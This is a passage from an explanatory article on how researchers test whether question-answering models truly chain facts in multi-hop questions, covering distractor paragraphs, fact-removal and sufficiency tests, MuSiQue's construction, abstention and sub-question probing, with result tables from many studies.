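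Doubling the number of false paragraphs partly tests whether a model chains facts, because the number of other companies in the text shouldn't affect a model that follows Warrier to his employer. The retrained baseline fell from 37.7 to 34.1, while the retrained baseline that marks supporting facts fell only from 44.7 to 43.4. The second model is therefore more likely to have learned to chain, but it could instead have learned to find the two pieces of evidence separately. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) reports that XLNet, a 2019 language model, could be trained to reach a joint F1 of 47 on Jiang and Bansal's questions without connecting the gold paragraphs, compared with 36 on a test that also includes contexts with a fact missing.

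### Complete false chains

AddDoc no longer misleads newer models. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three open language models on 2,000 of its questions. Llama 2 13B's F1 went from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama 2 70B's went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral 8x7B's stayed at 58.0. These models may not use the shortcut that AddDoc blocks, or they may notice that a racetrack is not a software company, so the lack of a drop doesn't show that they chain facts.

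Bhuiya and colleagues therefore built false paragraphs that read naturally and connect with each other. They started from HotpotQA questions that people had already split into two sub-questions, changed a detail in one of them, and had GPT-4 write a short encyclopedia-style paragraph for each hop of the altered question. One original question is about who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes created the remake. The first false paragraph describes *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and the second names Jonathan Fields as the creator of its 2003 remake. With these paragraphs in the text, GPT-4 changed its answer from Dawes to Fields.

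The false paragraphs replaced ordinary distractors and averaged 81 words, compared with 96 for HotpotQA's own. The table gives F1 for four language models and for Longformer, an older network trained on HotpotQA. The language models were given worked examples and wrote out their reasoning. The last two columns compare false paragraphs that form a complete chain with ones taken from different chains.

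| Model | F1, ordinary | F1, false paragraphs | Loss, connected | Loss, not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

Adding two false paragraphs lowered GPT-4's score by 7.2 points, and adding four lowered it by 14.1. GPT-4 answered only 250 questions, so the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

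The results are harder to interpret than AddDoc's. A model that answers "Jonathan Fields" may have skipped the first hop and gone straight to the words "2003 remake". But it may also have followed the false chain from *Road Blaster* to its remake, connecting two facts but failing to check who developed the game. In the last two columns, a complete false chain seems to hurt the Llama models and Mixtral more than unconnected false paragraphs do. But except for Llama 2 13B, even these models lost most of those points when the paragraphs didn't connect, and GPT-3.5 lost slightly more than it did with a complete chain.

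Some of the false answers are also not clearly wrong. One question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. In the false chain, they play "playoff games" at another arena, which could also be a home arena because a team usually plays some of its playoff games at home.

Bhuiya and colleagues tested five people on 49 questions and concluded that the false paragraphs don't trouble human readers. The participants saw only the relevant sentences, chose from four or five possible answers to each question, and averaged 70.6% correct. The group's most popular answer was correct 84.6% of the time. Nobody answered the questions without the false sentences, so the study can't show how much difference those sentences made.

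### Models from 2025

Yun and colleagues built CRiT-QA from MuSiQue's questions. They used a language model to replace the entities along the true chain with invented ones and rewrite the gold paragraphs to match. The model then wrote false chains that diverge from the true one at different hops. For example, a two-hop question has one false chain that goes wrong at the first hop and another that goes wrong at the second.

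| Text given to the model | EM, Qwen2.5 7B | EM, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gold paragraphs, real facts | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Gold paragraphs, invented facts | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |

The false chains lowered Gemini's score by only 3.1 points, less than half as much as making the facts fictional did. That figure is uncertain, because in their main results Yun and colleagues report 44.3 instead of 47.7 for Gemini in the final condition and don't explain the difference. GPT-4o scored 39.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.3 in that condition, but Yun and colleagues didn't test either model on the fictional facts alone, so we can't tell how much the false chains lowered their scores.

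The false chains were added to the gold paragraphs instead of replacing other distractors, so they also made the text longer. Part of Gemini's small loss may come from this extra length rather than from the second answers in the chains.

### Distraction or a missing hop?

A model that can connect the facts may still score lower on any of these tests because it has trouble finding them in text that is longer, stranger or more repetitive than usual.

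Extra length can lower accuracy even when it contains nothing misleading. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted 7,500 blank spaces between the facts of school mathematics problems and the question, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points. However, ten HotpotQA paragraphs total only about 1,000 words, and Jiang and Bansal, Min and colleagues, and Bhuiya and colleagues all replaced paragraphs instead of adding more. Length is a more serious objection to CRiT-QA than to these three studies.

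The number of similar paragraphs matters too. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) removed distractors from MuSiQue questions and lengthened the remaining paragraphs to fill the space, keeping the evidence in roughly the same position. Most models did 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, although Qwen2 hardly changed. When the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models improved as the number of documents grew, so for those models the harm came from the distractors' resemblance to the question.

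Even random text can hurt some models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors resembling the question cut the performance of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by 80.6%, while random documents alone cut it by 64.2%. A tester who had tried only the distractors resembling the question might have blamed the whole loss on misleading content.

Even rearranging the same paragraphs can change the score. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave models two gold documents and 16 distractors. Ministral 8B's answer exactly matched the reference answer on 29.7% of MuSiQue questions when both gold documents were among the first six, but on 18.7% when they were among the middle six. Telling the models which two documents to use raised their scores by up to 12 points. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models could often combine the facts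 but had overlooked one of them.

That inference doesn't fully apply to the Tata question. The model needs the first hop to choose the paragraph on Tata Consultancy Services over the one on Valencia Street Circuit. If a tester points to the right paragraph, the model no longer has to make that choice and can answer "Mumbai" without using the fact about Warrier.

A better control keeps the false paragraph but removes the second answer. The tester could delete only the words about Delhi from the description of Valencia Street Circuit Limited. The text would be just as odd and nearly as long, and the gold paragraphs could stay where they were. If the score fell as much as before, distraction would be the likely cause. If it fell only when the false paragraph mentioned a headquarters, the model must have been relying on that clue to find the answer.

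The wrong answers also help show why a model failed. A model that can no longer follow the text should make varied mistakes, while one that looks for any company with a headquarters should mostly answer "Delhi".

The tester can also change the link itself. If Warrier's paragraph now names Valencia Street Circuit Limited as his employer and everything else stays the same, the right answer becomes "Delhi". A model that follows the link should switch to that answer, while a model that has only learned to recognise false paragraphs should still answer "Mumbai". A model that learned in training where Warrier worked might also answer "Mumbai", so this control works best with fictional people and companies.

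## Removing a supporting fact

A model that has to connect two facts should fail when one of them is missing. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi and colleagues turn this idea into a test that works on any dataset with marked supporting facts, without inventing new paragraphs. The test checks for *disconnected reasoning*, in which a model answers by combining outputs from separate parts of the evidence without using any fact to select another.

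One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent that year. A reader who connects them uses the year from the first fact to pick out India. But only one fact in the text mentions a country becoming independent, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began. It can also find the other supporting fact on its own, because no other fact mentions the Cold War. The model would then get full marks for both the answer and the evidence without having used either fact to find the other.

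### Running the model without each fact

Let $C$ be the text, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the two supporting facts, and $M$ the model. The tester asks the question $Q$ twice, leaving out one fact each time:

$$a_1 = M(Q,\, C \setminus \{f_1\}), \qquad a_2 = M(Q,\, C \setminus \{f_2\})$$

The symbol $\setminus$ means "without", and each answer $a$ has a score $s(a)$ for the model's confidence in it. If $A$ is the right answer, the model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning when

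$$A = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

The tester removes each of the two facts in turn, keeps the more confident of the model's two answers, and checks whether it is right. Suppose a model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.8 without the Cold War fact, and names another country with a confidence of 0.3 without the fact about India. The tester keeps "India". The model never saw both facts at once, so it cannot have connected them.

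For the evidence, the tester combines the facts the model selected in the two runs and checks whether the combined set contains exactly $f_1$ and $f_2$.

On HotpotQA, each "fact" is a whole gold paragraph, because Trivedi and colleagues found the sentence markings too unreliable. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that exactly one gold paragraph contains the answer in 502 of 700 questions. For those questions, the answer usually stays in the text in only one of the two runs, so the test mostly measures whether the model can pick out the answer without the other gold paragraph.

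A question with $n$ supporting facts has more than one possible split. Each fact can go into either of two groups, which gives $2^n$ arrangements. Two of these leave a group empty, and the rest come in pairs that differ only in which group is called the first. That leaves

$$\frac{2^n - 2}{2} = 2^{n-1} - 1$$

splits, or one for two facts, three for three and seven for four. For each split, the tester removes one group and then the other. If any split produces the right answer, the question counts as open to disconnected reasoning. Testing every split matters because a model might connect the first two facts of a three-step chain but find the third by itself. Only a split that keeps the first two together would reveal this.

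### How much of the score is left

To estimate how much of a model's score disconnected reasoning could explain, Trivedi and colleagues compare its result on each question with and without the full text, and take the lower of the two. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Question | F1, full text | F1, facts removed | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
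| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Disconnected reasoning could account for 0.375 of this model's 0.70, which leaves 0.325. The lower score for each question is the right one to use because the model may answer correctly only when a fact is missing. It did so on question 4, so that point was never part of the 0.70.

XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could explain all but about 17.5 points of this. The 2018 baseline, as rebuilt by Trivedi and colleagues, scored 60.2, and roughly the same number of its points could not be explained this way. Nearly all of XLNet's lead therefore came from questions that a model could answer without connecting the paragraphs. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, of which disconnected reasoning could explain all but 3.

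A model might handle text with a missing gold paragraph poorly if it was never trained on any. Trivedi and colleagues therefore repeated the test after briefly training the models on 1% and 5% of the altered questions, and the results hardly changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot combine facts from different paragraphs. Its F1 was 67.4, and nearly all of that score was correctly classified as disconnected reasoning.

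They also trained the ordinary XLNet on the altered questions to see how much disconnected reasoning HotpotQA allows. It reached an F1 of 59.8 for answers, 75.7 for supporting sentences and 91.2 for supporting paragraphs. A model can find almost all the right paragraphs without using one to look for the other, so a high evidence score does not show that it chains facts. Disconnected reasoning can score higher than 59.8 on answers, as the one-paragraph version did.

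### Could have, or did?

A model may connect the facts when it has both and guess well when it has only one, so the points it still scores after one is removed provide no evidence of chaining, but they don't show that it failed to chain when it had both. Trivedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they present the test as a measure of how much models do rely on disconnected reasoning, not just how much they could. The graduate students in Min and colleagues' study did almost as well without the paragraph leading to the answer as with it. By the logic of this test, most of the students' score would count as disconnected, although they could certainly connect two paragraphs.

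The remaining points do not prove chaining either. When the tester removes the paragraph with the right answer, a model may become more confident in a wrong answer simply because the right one is no longer a candidate. The tester would then keep the wrong answer and count the question as one that needs both facts.

Stored knowledge causes a different error. A model that learned in training that the Cold War began in 1947 can connect that date to a passage about India's independence, even after the tester has deleted the Cold War fact. The test would class this as disconnected reasoning, which Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge is unfair to the model. This was a minor concern for the 2018 baseline but is a serious one for current language models, which have learned much of Wikipedia, so a tester also has to measure what the model can answer without the text.

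Bhuiya and colleagues ran a simpler version on Llama 2 13B, removing only the paragraph that leads to the answer. The F1 was 68.7 with the full text and 44.2 without that paragraph. Llama had not been trained specifically on HotpotQA, so it presumably hadn't learned shortcuts from that dataset. The drop of 24.5 points is a rough figure, because the two scores come from sets of different sizes (4,174 and 5,000 questions) and the same model scored only 50.8 on HotpotQA in another part of the study.

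Researchers have also used the test to judge new training methods. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) reports that its method reduces disconnected reasoning by this measure. But a lower score is ambiguous, because a method could also lower it by making a model worse at answering from partial text.

### Asking whether the evidence is complete

Selecting each fact separately doesn't reveal when one is missing. In the Cold War example, the text also mentions a war that began in 1950. If the tester deletes the Cold War fact, a model that selects facts this way may choose the other war instead, still answer India and treat the evidence as complete. A model that compares the years would detect that 1950 and 1947 don't match.

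Trivedi and colleagues built a *sufficiency test* on this difference. Each question comes in three versions. Two versions each lack one gold paragraph, and the third has both but lacks a distractor, so all three have nine paragraphs. The model must label each version as sufficient or insufficient. If it gets all three labels right, it receives its usual score for the answer to the complete version. Otherwise it receives 0, so a model that always chooses the same label scores 0 on every question.

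The test cut the F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. To check whether requiring three correct results would lower scores by itself, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, removed a random distractor from each and required correct results on all three. XLNet's exact match (EM) barely fell.

Some of the labels may also be wrong, because a distractor can supply the missing fact. One question asks whether Greg Costikyan and John Dolmayan had the same profession. Without Dolmayan's paragraph, a reader can still learn that he was a drummer from the paragraph on his band, System of a Down. In a check of 115 distractors, people found only 2 that could replace a gold paragraph. Each question has eight distractors, so at this rate about 13% of questions would have at least one replacement. Trivedi and colleagues estimate that this would lower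 a human's EM by about 6 points, whereas their models' EM fell by about 18.

A model can still pass the sufficiency test without connecting facts, by counting the paragraphs that look like evidence. The version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time labelled a text as sufficient whenever it found at least two such paragraphs, and it reached an F1 of 44.1. This works because HotpotQA's gold paragraphs are easy to tell from the distractors.

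The sufficiency test nevertheless leaves less room for disconnected reasoning than Jiang and Bansal's misleading paragraphs do. Disconnected reasoning reaches a joint F1 of 36 under the sufficiency test, 47 with the misleading paragraphs, and 33 with both together. The comparison somewhat favours the sufficiency test, because that test also deducts points for wrong labels.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that this test is also fairer to models with stored knowledge, because a model that connects information should be better at judging whether the text is sufficient. That is doubtful for a current language model, because one that already knows when the Cold War began may reasonably judge the shortened text sufficient and score 0. The instructions would have to make clear that only facts in the text count.

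### Building questions that need every step

The same researchers then designed *MuSiQue* to prevent disconnected reasoning instead of measuring it afterwards. In one example, they combine the single-hop questions "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Let $q_j$ be a sub-question with the answer $a_j$, and let $q_i$ be a later sub-question that mentions $a_j$. The designers wanted every such pair to satisfy

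$$M(q_i^{m_j};\, C) \neq a_i \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_i;\, \varnothing) \neq a_i$$

Here $q_i^{m_j}$ is the later sub-question with $a_j$ hidden, and $\varnothing$ means no text. So a strong model $M$ should fail if the earlier answer is hidden or if it has no text to read. The second condition is meant to apply to the first sub-question too.

The procedure has six main steps:

1. The designers collected single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia. They dropped any question for which none of five trained models produced even a partly correct answer, since its reference answer was probably wrong.
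2. They paired two questions when the second mentioned the answer to the first, and used three automatic checks to make sure that both meant the same person or thing.
3. They discarded pairs with shortcuts. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, because models could often answer them with the linking name hidden. Of the first questions, which models had to answer without any text, 74.5% passed.
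4. They joined the remaining pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops.
5. They kept every sub-question, intermediate answer and supporting paragraph in the training set out of the evaluation sets, and gave each question 20 paragraphs.
6. Seventeen paid workers turned the sub-questions into natural questions and rejected about 8% of the links because the two names referred to different things.

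The result was 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four.

Step 5 made a large difference. With an ordinary random split, a model given the paragraphs but *not the question* had an F1 of 69.5, compared with 3.4 on the finished dataset. It had presumably been trained on the same sub-questions and memorized which paragraphs and answers went with them.

The best F1 from disconnected reasoning was 37.8 on MuSiQue and 68.8 on HotpotQA, with the same model design and equally large training sets. MuSiQue still has some shortcuts. When its designers repeated step 3 on the validation questions, with models trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the second questions failed the filter.

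### Scores that fall with each hop

A tester can also look at how accuracy changes with the number of hops. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes a chain of $k$ steps with probability $p^k$. A model that skips to the last step and succeeds with probability $r$ has the same accuracy at any chain length.

Two of the systems tested on *MuSiQue* fit this contrast well. One splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in order. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A 76% chance of success at each step would give 58, 44 and 33, although F1 is not strictly a probability. The other system reads everything at once, and its F1 stayed around 42 whatever the number of hops. A shortcut would explain this, but so might other differences between the questions.

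The best of these systems had an overall F1 of 49.8, about 28 points below the human score of 78.0. The designers report that this gap is three times the one on HotpotQA. They calculated the human score on 125 questions, using the most common of three people's answers to each. Using the best of the three answers instead raised the score to 88.6.

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with an unanswerable twin, made by removing every paragraph that contains the answer to one of its sub-questions. This is stricter than removing only the marked paragraph, because it also removes distractors that could replace that paragraph. A model scores only if it judges both twins correctly. The best system's F1 fell from 52.3 to 34.8 on the test set, and the F1 of a model reading one paragraph fell from 35.7 to 2.3. In a check of 50 examples, a human reader agreed with the label on 45.

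### MuSiQue in 2026

The gap between people and models has since closed. Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026), in *Toryx Stratum*, tested leading commercial models on 300 questions from each dataset. They gave the models about 35 passages per HotpotQA question and 45 per MuSiQue question, always including the supporting ones.

| Model | HotpotQA, EM | HotpotQA, F1 | MuSiQue, EM | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
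| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.7 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 77.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.7 | 81.9 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.0 | 79.1 | 62.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-6.1 | 62.3 | 78.9 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3 | 80.1 | 58.0 | 74.5 |

These F1 scores are level with the human 78.0, though on different questions and with more passages. They may be slightly inflated, because Sánchez and colleagues tested eleven models on the same 300 MuSiQue questions and chose the five that scored best. The questions have also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

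Faults in the dataset probably account for many of the remaining errors. *Panini* (2026), which describes a memory system for language models, reports a manual review of MuSiQue questions, assisted by language models. The reviewers judged 766 questions answerable from the source documents and 153 (17%) unanswerable because of missing evidence, annotation errors or ambiguity.

*Sufficient Context* gives a much higher figure. Its automatic rater, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of MuSiQue questions. The rater had matched human judgments on 93% of 115 test cases, but those came from other datasets. A rater has to find and connect up to four facts to recognise that a text is sufficient for a MuSiQue question. If it misses a connection, it will label a complete text insufficient, so the 55.4% may partly reflect the rater's failures to chain facts.

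### Do models notice that a fact is missing?

Toryx's own system provides an unplanned removal test. It selects up to ten passages and gives them to a language model with 30 billion parameters. For 55 of the 300 MuSiQue questions, the selection left out at least one supporting passage. The model answered 7 of those exactly right (12.7%), compared with 64.5% of the others. Those 55 questions may simply be harder, but the difference is much larger than the 11.5 points that Tao and colleagues' models lost when facts were missing from HotpotQA. The model declined to answer only 39 of the 300 questions, so it must have given a wrong answer to at least some of the 55.

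*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that many models, even the leading ones of the time, answer when they should decline, across a wide range of datasets. Irrelevant or incomplete text can make the problem worse. In *Sufficient Context*, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no text but only 18.6% when it had retrieved passages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that fall is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer.

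*CLADE* (2026) compares partial evidence with no evidence. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read a page that either didn't address the question or gave only the broad category of the answer. On average, the models declined to answer 28.5 percentage points more often with the unhelpful page than with no page, but only 14.7 points more often with the partly helpful page. About half of the additional answers they gave with the partly helpful page were wrong. Removing one fact from a multi-hop question also leaves partial evidence, so a model may well guess where it would have declined if both facts were missing.

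*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a study of small models in which telling them to decline worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A tester who removes a fact should therefore tell the model that it may decline. Otherwise, the model might give a wrong answer only because the prompt didn't offer that option.

Testers can also compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the fact. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does this with language puzzles, deleting one example from each puzzle to make it unsolvable. The comparison helps testers tell whether a model responds to the missing information or is just cautious about questions of that kind.

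Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, show models the same three-hop MuSiQue question with none, one, two or all three of its supporting paragraphs. Distractors bring the total to three each time, so the number of paragraphs doesn't reveal how many are supporting. They treat a text's sufficiency as the probability that a particular model will answer correctly from it, rather than a yes-or-no property, so it depends on what the model already knows. This definition avoids penalising stored knowledge, but it treats a text as sufficient even if the model reaches the answer by a shortcut.

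Li and colleagues then asked each model whether it had enough information, and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to answering instead of seeking more. They scored how well this confidence separated correct from incorrect answers, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.750 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.738. The scores rose to 0.787 and 0.830 after the models were trained on questions with varying amounts of evidence. The confidence of these 2026 models was therefore of some use in predicting their errors, but far from reliable.

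Even a small model can learn to decline to answer when a supporting fact is missing. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset. A version trained only on complete evidence never declined. A version also trained on incomplete evidence declined 93.4% of the time when the evidence was incomplete. On 80.7% of questions, it switched from declining to answering exactly when the evidence became sufficient.

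The model could have learned to decline by counting relevant-looking paragraphs, as the one-paragraph XLNet did. A tester can make counting useless by replacing the removed fact with a similar one that breaks the chain. For example, the text could date the start of a different war to 1950 and never mention the Cold War. It would still contain one fact about a war and one about a country's independence, so a model would have a reason to decline only if it checked whether the two facts fit together.

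## Checking the intermediate answers

A tester can ask the model for each intermediate fact instead of changing the text. A model that found "Malfunkshun" by working out which member of Mother Love Bone had died should also be able to name Andrew Wood.

### Asking the sub-questions one at a time

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tried this on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA's development set, to see whether systems built for multi-hop questions could also answer the simpler questions inside them. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. It splits into two sub-questions:

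1. In which film does Schwarzenegger play that role? (*End of Days*)
2. In what year did Guns N' Roses perform a promo for *End of Days*? (1999)

A model correctly answered "1999" to the full question and to the second sub-question, but it answered "True Lies" to the first. *True Lies* is another Schwarzenegger film, described in one of the distractors. The model may have found the year by matching the band's name in the question with the words around "1999" in the text, without identifying the film.

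A program split each question into two sub-questions and used the title linking the two gold paragraphs as the answer to the first. The second sub-question names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the full question. A person then corrected the results and removed questions that didn't need two hops or had a wrong reference answer.

Three systems from 2019 answered the full questions and the sub-questions in the distractor setting. The table gives the percentage of questions with each combination of right and wrong answers. The first figure in each cell counts only exact matches as right, and the second also accepts near matches.

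| Full question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 23.0 / 36.3 | 31.3 / 47.4 | 26.7 / 40.9 |
| right | right | wrong | 9.7 / 11.9 | 7.2 / 8.5 | 5.8 / 6.1 |
| right | wrong | right | 17.9 / 16.4 | 19.1 / 17.2 | 17.8 / 16.5 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 7.5 / 6.5 | 5.5 / 3.9 | 2.9 / 3.4 |
| wrong | right | right | 4.9 / 4.2 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 4.5 |
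| wrong | right | wrong | 17.0 / 12.1 | 18.6 / 11.1 | 22.5 / 15.2 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 3.5 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 1.9 | 5.9 / 5.6 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16.5 / 9.5 | 11.9 / 6.0 | 14.8 / 7.8 |

By exact match, DFGN answered 58.1% of the full questions correctly. The share of these with at least one failed sub-question was

$$\frac{9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5}{58.1} = 60.4\%$$

The same calculation gives 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA.

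The rates fall to 48.9%, 38.4% and 38.9% when near matches count as correct. A near match has an F1 above 0.8, or above 0.6 if one answer contains the other. These lower rates are the better estimate because exact match requires the reference wording in all three answers before a question counts as fully right, so a correct sub-answer with an extra word counts as a failed hop. The looser rule also raises DFGN's correct full answers from 58.1% to 71.1%, and the row in which everything is right grows by about the same amount.

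The table contains stronger evidence of shortcuts than these rates. Scored by near match, DFGN answered the full question correctly 90% of the time when it got both sub-questions right, and 84% of the time when it got only the second right. The figures are 92% and 90% for DecompRC, and 90% and 75% for CogQA. If the systems had needed the first hop to find the answer, their accuracy should have fallen much more when they got that hop wrong.

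### Do the systems just stumble on short questions?

The three systems had trained on HotpotQA's long questions, so they might fail a short one because its form is unfamiliar. Failures on the second sub-question suggest that this happens. That sub-question has the same answer as the full question and gives more information by naming the bridge entity, so a shortcut that works on the full question should usually work on it too. Yet with near matches counted as correct, DFGN still failed the second sub-question for 26% of the full questions it had answered correctly, DecompRC for 16% and CogQA for 14%.

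Skipping the first hop can hardly explain these failures. The systems failed the first sub-question on 32%, 27% and 30% of the questions they answered correctly. If short questions caused as many errors on the second sub-question, they would explain roughly half of CogQA's failures and most of DFGN's.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) further supports the objection. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to answer questions and write out the facts behind each answer, then altered the questions, for example by asking only a sub-question or by changing "born first" to "born later". On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset similar to HotpotQA, the network answered only 37.5% of the altered questions correctly even when it had produced the right facts.

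Models trained only on full questions can often answer the sub-questions too. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tested two such models, T5 and BART, on 676 HotpotQA questions and judged the answers by hand. T5 answered 85% of the sub-questions correctly when it got the full question right, and 64% when it got the full question wrong. BART's figures were 86% and 61%.

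Each question has two sub-questions, so T5's 15% failure rate means that between 15% and 30% of its correct full answers came with at least one failed sub-question. This range is lower than the rates for Tang and colleagues' systems, but T5 and BART read only the gold paragraphs, so no distractor could lead them to *True Lies*.

Seeing the sub-answers can help people judge a model slightly better. Xie and colleagues asked 50 participants to predict whether T5 had answered questions correctly, from a set in which half the answers were right. Participants were correct 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and answer, and 63.5% when they also saw the sub-questions and T5's replies.

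### The compositionality gap

A model can also answer both sub-questions correctly and get the full question wrong. Press and colleagues (2022) called the frequency of this failure the *compositionality gap*. They tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately.

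Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. If $x$ is *Hamlet*, the first hop gives $f(x)$, Denmark, and the second gives $g(f(x))$, Copenhagen. The gap covers cases where a model gets

$$x \rightarrow f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \rightarrow g(f(x))$$

right but $x \rightarrow g(f(x))$ wrong.

Published percentages can be hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Counting near matches as correct, DFGN got both sub-answers right but the full answer wrong on 4.2% of all questions. That is 10.4% of the questions for which it had both sub-answers, and 14.5% of the full questions it got wrong. The 10.4% figure is the most useful for judging whether a system can combine facts, because it excludes questions where the system lacked one. The equivalent figure is 7.8% for DecompRC and 9.9% for CogQA.

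Newer models have the gap too. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms it for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models on a wider range of tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 19 or 20 of 20 first hops and all 20 second hops correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. The models typically stopped one hop early, for example answering "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen".

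The HotpotQA gap may be smaller partly because the HotpotQA systems could read the facts, whereas these models had to recall them. Shortcuts may also narrow it, because a system that finds "1999" without identifying the film gets the full question right without combining any facts. A small gap on HotpotQA is therefore not evidence of chaining.

A large gap is also ambiguous. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a sub-question correctly once without being able to recall the fact reliably. If a model recalled each of two facts on 90% of attempts, it would recall both on only 81%, so it would fail 19% of the full questions even if it combined facts perfectly. The remedy is to ask for each fact in several wordings and count only the facts the model gets right consistently.

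### Facts in two languages

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) reused Tang and colleagues' sub-questions. They discarded any question that their models could answer with a paragraph missing, then gave Google's Gemma 3 27B the two gold paragraphs without distractors, sometimes in different languages. For example, the question about the actress who played Corliss Archer could come with an English paragraph on the film and a French one on Shirley Temple.

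| Failure | Languages | English | French | Russian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first sub-answer wrong, as % of right answers | all the same | 7 | 19 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| | mixed | 12 | 23 | 15 | 25 | 33 |
| Both sub-answers right, as % of wrong answers | all the same | 14 | 16 | 3 | 17 | 18 |
| | mixed | 11 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The columns give the language of the question. The rate of failed first sub-questions was highest, at 33%, for Chinese questions with at least one paragraph in another language. When everything was in English, the rate was 7%, compared with 22% to 25% for Tang and colleagues' three systems. Gemma is much newer than those systems, but it was also given no distractors.

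Some of the 33% may be due to how the model writes names. When languages were mixed, Gemma more often answered Chinese, Arabic and Russian questions in the wrong language. The first sub-answer is usually a name, so a model could identify the right person but be marked wrong for writing the name in Latin letters.

The model also seems to have used the first paragraph in many of the cases where it failed the first sub-question. Meng and colleagues deleted words from each paragraph and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The first paragraph accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and its share was usually larger when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. A wrong sub-answer therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the evidence for that hop.

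The opposite failure was most common, at 18%, when the questions and paragraphs were entirely in Chinese. Mixing languages usually lowered this rate, so the failure isn't specific to combining languages. On such questions, giving Gemma the sub-questions in order, along with its own earlier answers, raised its average F1 from 7.2 to 39.8. Asking it to think step by step helped less.

### Scoring four hops separately

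A longer chain gives a tester more places to look for a failure. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, wrote 967 four-hop questions and had people check each step. One asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the country of the author of *Candida*. The steps are:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? (Bernard Shaw)
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? (Ireland)
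3. How many different committees of three can be formed from seven people? (35)
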